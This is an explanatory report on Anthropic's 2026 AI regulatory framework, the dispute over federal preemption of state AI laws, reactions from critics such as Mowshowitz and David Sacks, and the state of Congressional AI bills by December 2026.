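Anthropic's 2025 proposal does not address whether a federal law should displace state laws, a question that was pressing by June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Next Web interpreted Anthropic's new position as a direct attack on this policy.

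Anthropic now says Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic says, federal law should displace state law only for functions Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states. Consumer protection and child safety would stay with the states.

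To see what this condition prevents, suppose Congress had enacted the 2025 text with a clause displacing state laws on the same subject. California would have lost its incident reports and its quarterly summaries on models used internally, and perhaps its protection for safety staff who report dangers. New York would have lost its 72-hour deadline, its registration system and the office that can update its rules. Developers would have gained 30 days to correct a breach without penalty. The federal law would have applied in every state, and it might have covered more companies if Congress had used Anthropic's example of $100 million in revenue. Overall, though, the authorities would have received less information than they do under SB 53.

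The new condition rules out that exchange, but it is unclear what "the strongest measures" are, because the document offers blocking powers as options. On a strict reading, Congress would have to give an agency power to stop deployments before it could displace any state law. A looser reading might allow weaker measures.

The second flaw is that Anthropic judges a federal law against its own framework rather than against the state laws that the federal law would replace. A federal law that copied the framework would meet Anthropic's condition, yet it could replace New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents with a 15-day one. It could also displace Illinois's compliance audits if Congress chose to take over that function.

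### Reactions to the framework

Mowshowitz summed up the duties on developers as "not ambitious obligations, but sure". He supported independent evaluation and narrow preemption, but thought the framework was far from sufficient, and noted that Anthropic admitted this. He wanted a catch-all category for unforeseen dangers, and large fines if fines were to be the main penalty. He also feared that the 10^25 figure would alarm people who overlooked the financial tests.

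His most serious criticism, that the proposals "entirely ignore" models that companies develop and use internally, is overstated. Risk reports would have to cover any substantially riskier model that a company uses internally, and the security rules would protect models still in development. But Anthropic proposes no check before a company starts using a new model internally, and the blocking powers apply to deployment. The attack on Hugging Face soon showed that this gap matters, because it began in an internal test.

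Mowshowitz also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. Soares accused Amodei of playing down that danger by giving it one "throwaway line" in a long essay about other things. His complaint is more about the essay's tone than the proposed rules, which would require developers to test for four risks, including loss of control.

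David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI czar, objected from the other side. In an exchange on X in August, he again accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or spending. Sacks then called an AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments known for their queues, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

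Sacks also used the phrase that month in a spoken attack on a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. He said the body would test and approve models before release, and that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. The partisan website Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his remarks.

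The June framework doesn't require approval before release, so its text would not create the queue Sacks describes, though Amodei invited the comparison by choosing the FAA as his model. A queue could still form if Congress made outside review a condition of release while there were few qualified evaluators. The charge of regulatory capture is weak for start-ups, because the thresholds exempt them. It is stronger for a rival just above the thresholds, which would have to write the same reports as Anthropic with far less money. Kahn replied to Sacks that regulated industries can remain competitive, citing San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants.

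In September Sacks added another objection. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he told Amodei and Sam Altman to stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", arguing that the prospect of lawsuits already gave both companies good reason to be careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, observed that Europe had already chosen strict product liability rules for AI, due to start on 9 December. If Sacks meant the June framework, he misdescribed it, because Anthropic explicitly rejected immunity for companies that comply. Like Anthropic's earlier critics, he thinks liability matters, but he would rely on it instead of a regulator.

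### Congress by December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of this. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. Several proposals overlap with Anthropic's, and most of the dispute is about preemption.

The first, a draft called the Great American AI Act, appeared a few days before the framework. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that it came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have required independent audits. It would have displaced state laws on developing AI but not those on deploying it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year preemption,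 as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator who signed it, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The word "new" may leave room to argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stand. This "floor preemption" would protect the states better than Anthropic's condition, because it compares the federal law with the state laws themselves. Trahan has not released the revised text.

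*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft comes closest to the power Anthropic asked for. It would also override state AI laws, and Anthropic would accept that only if the federal regime were strong enough and the override narrow.

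The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but it considers the form of any legislation unclear. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, and warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

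Amodei published another appeal to Congress on 30 November, with proposals in five areas. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) said his ideas had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
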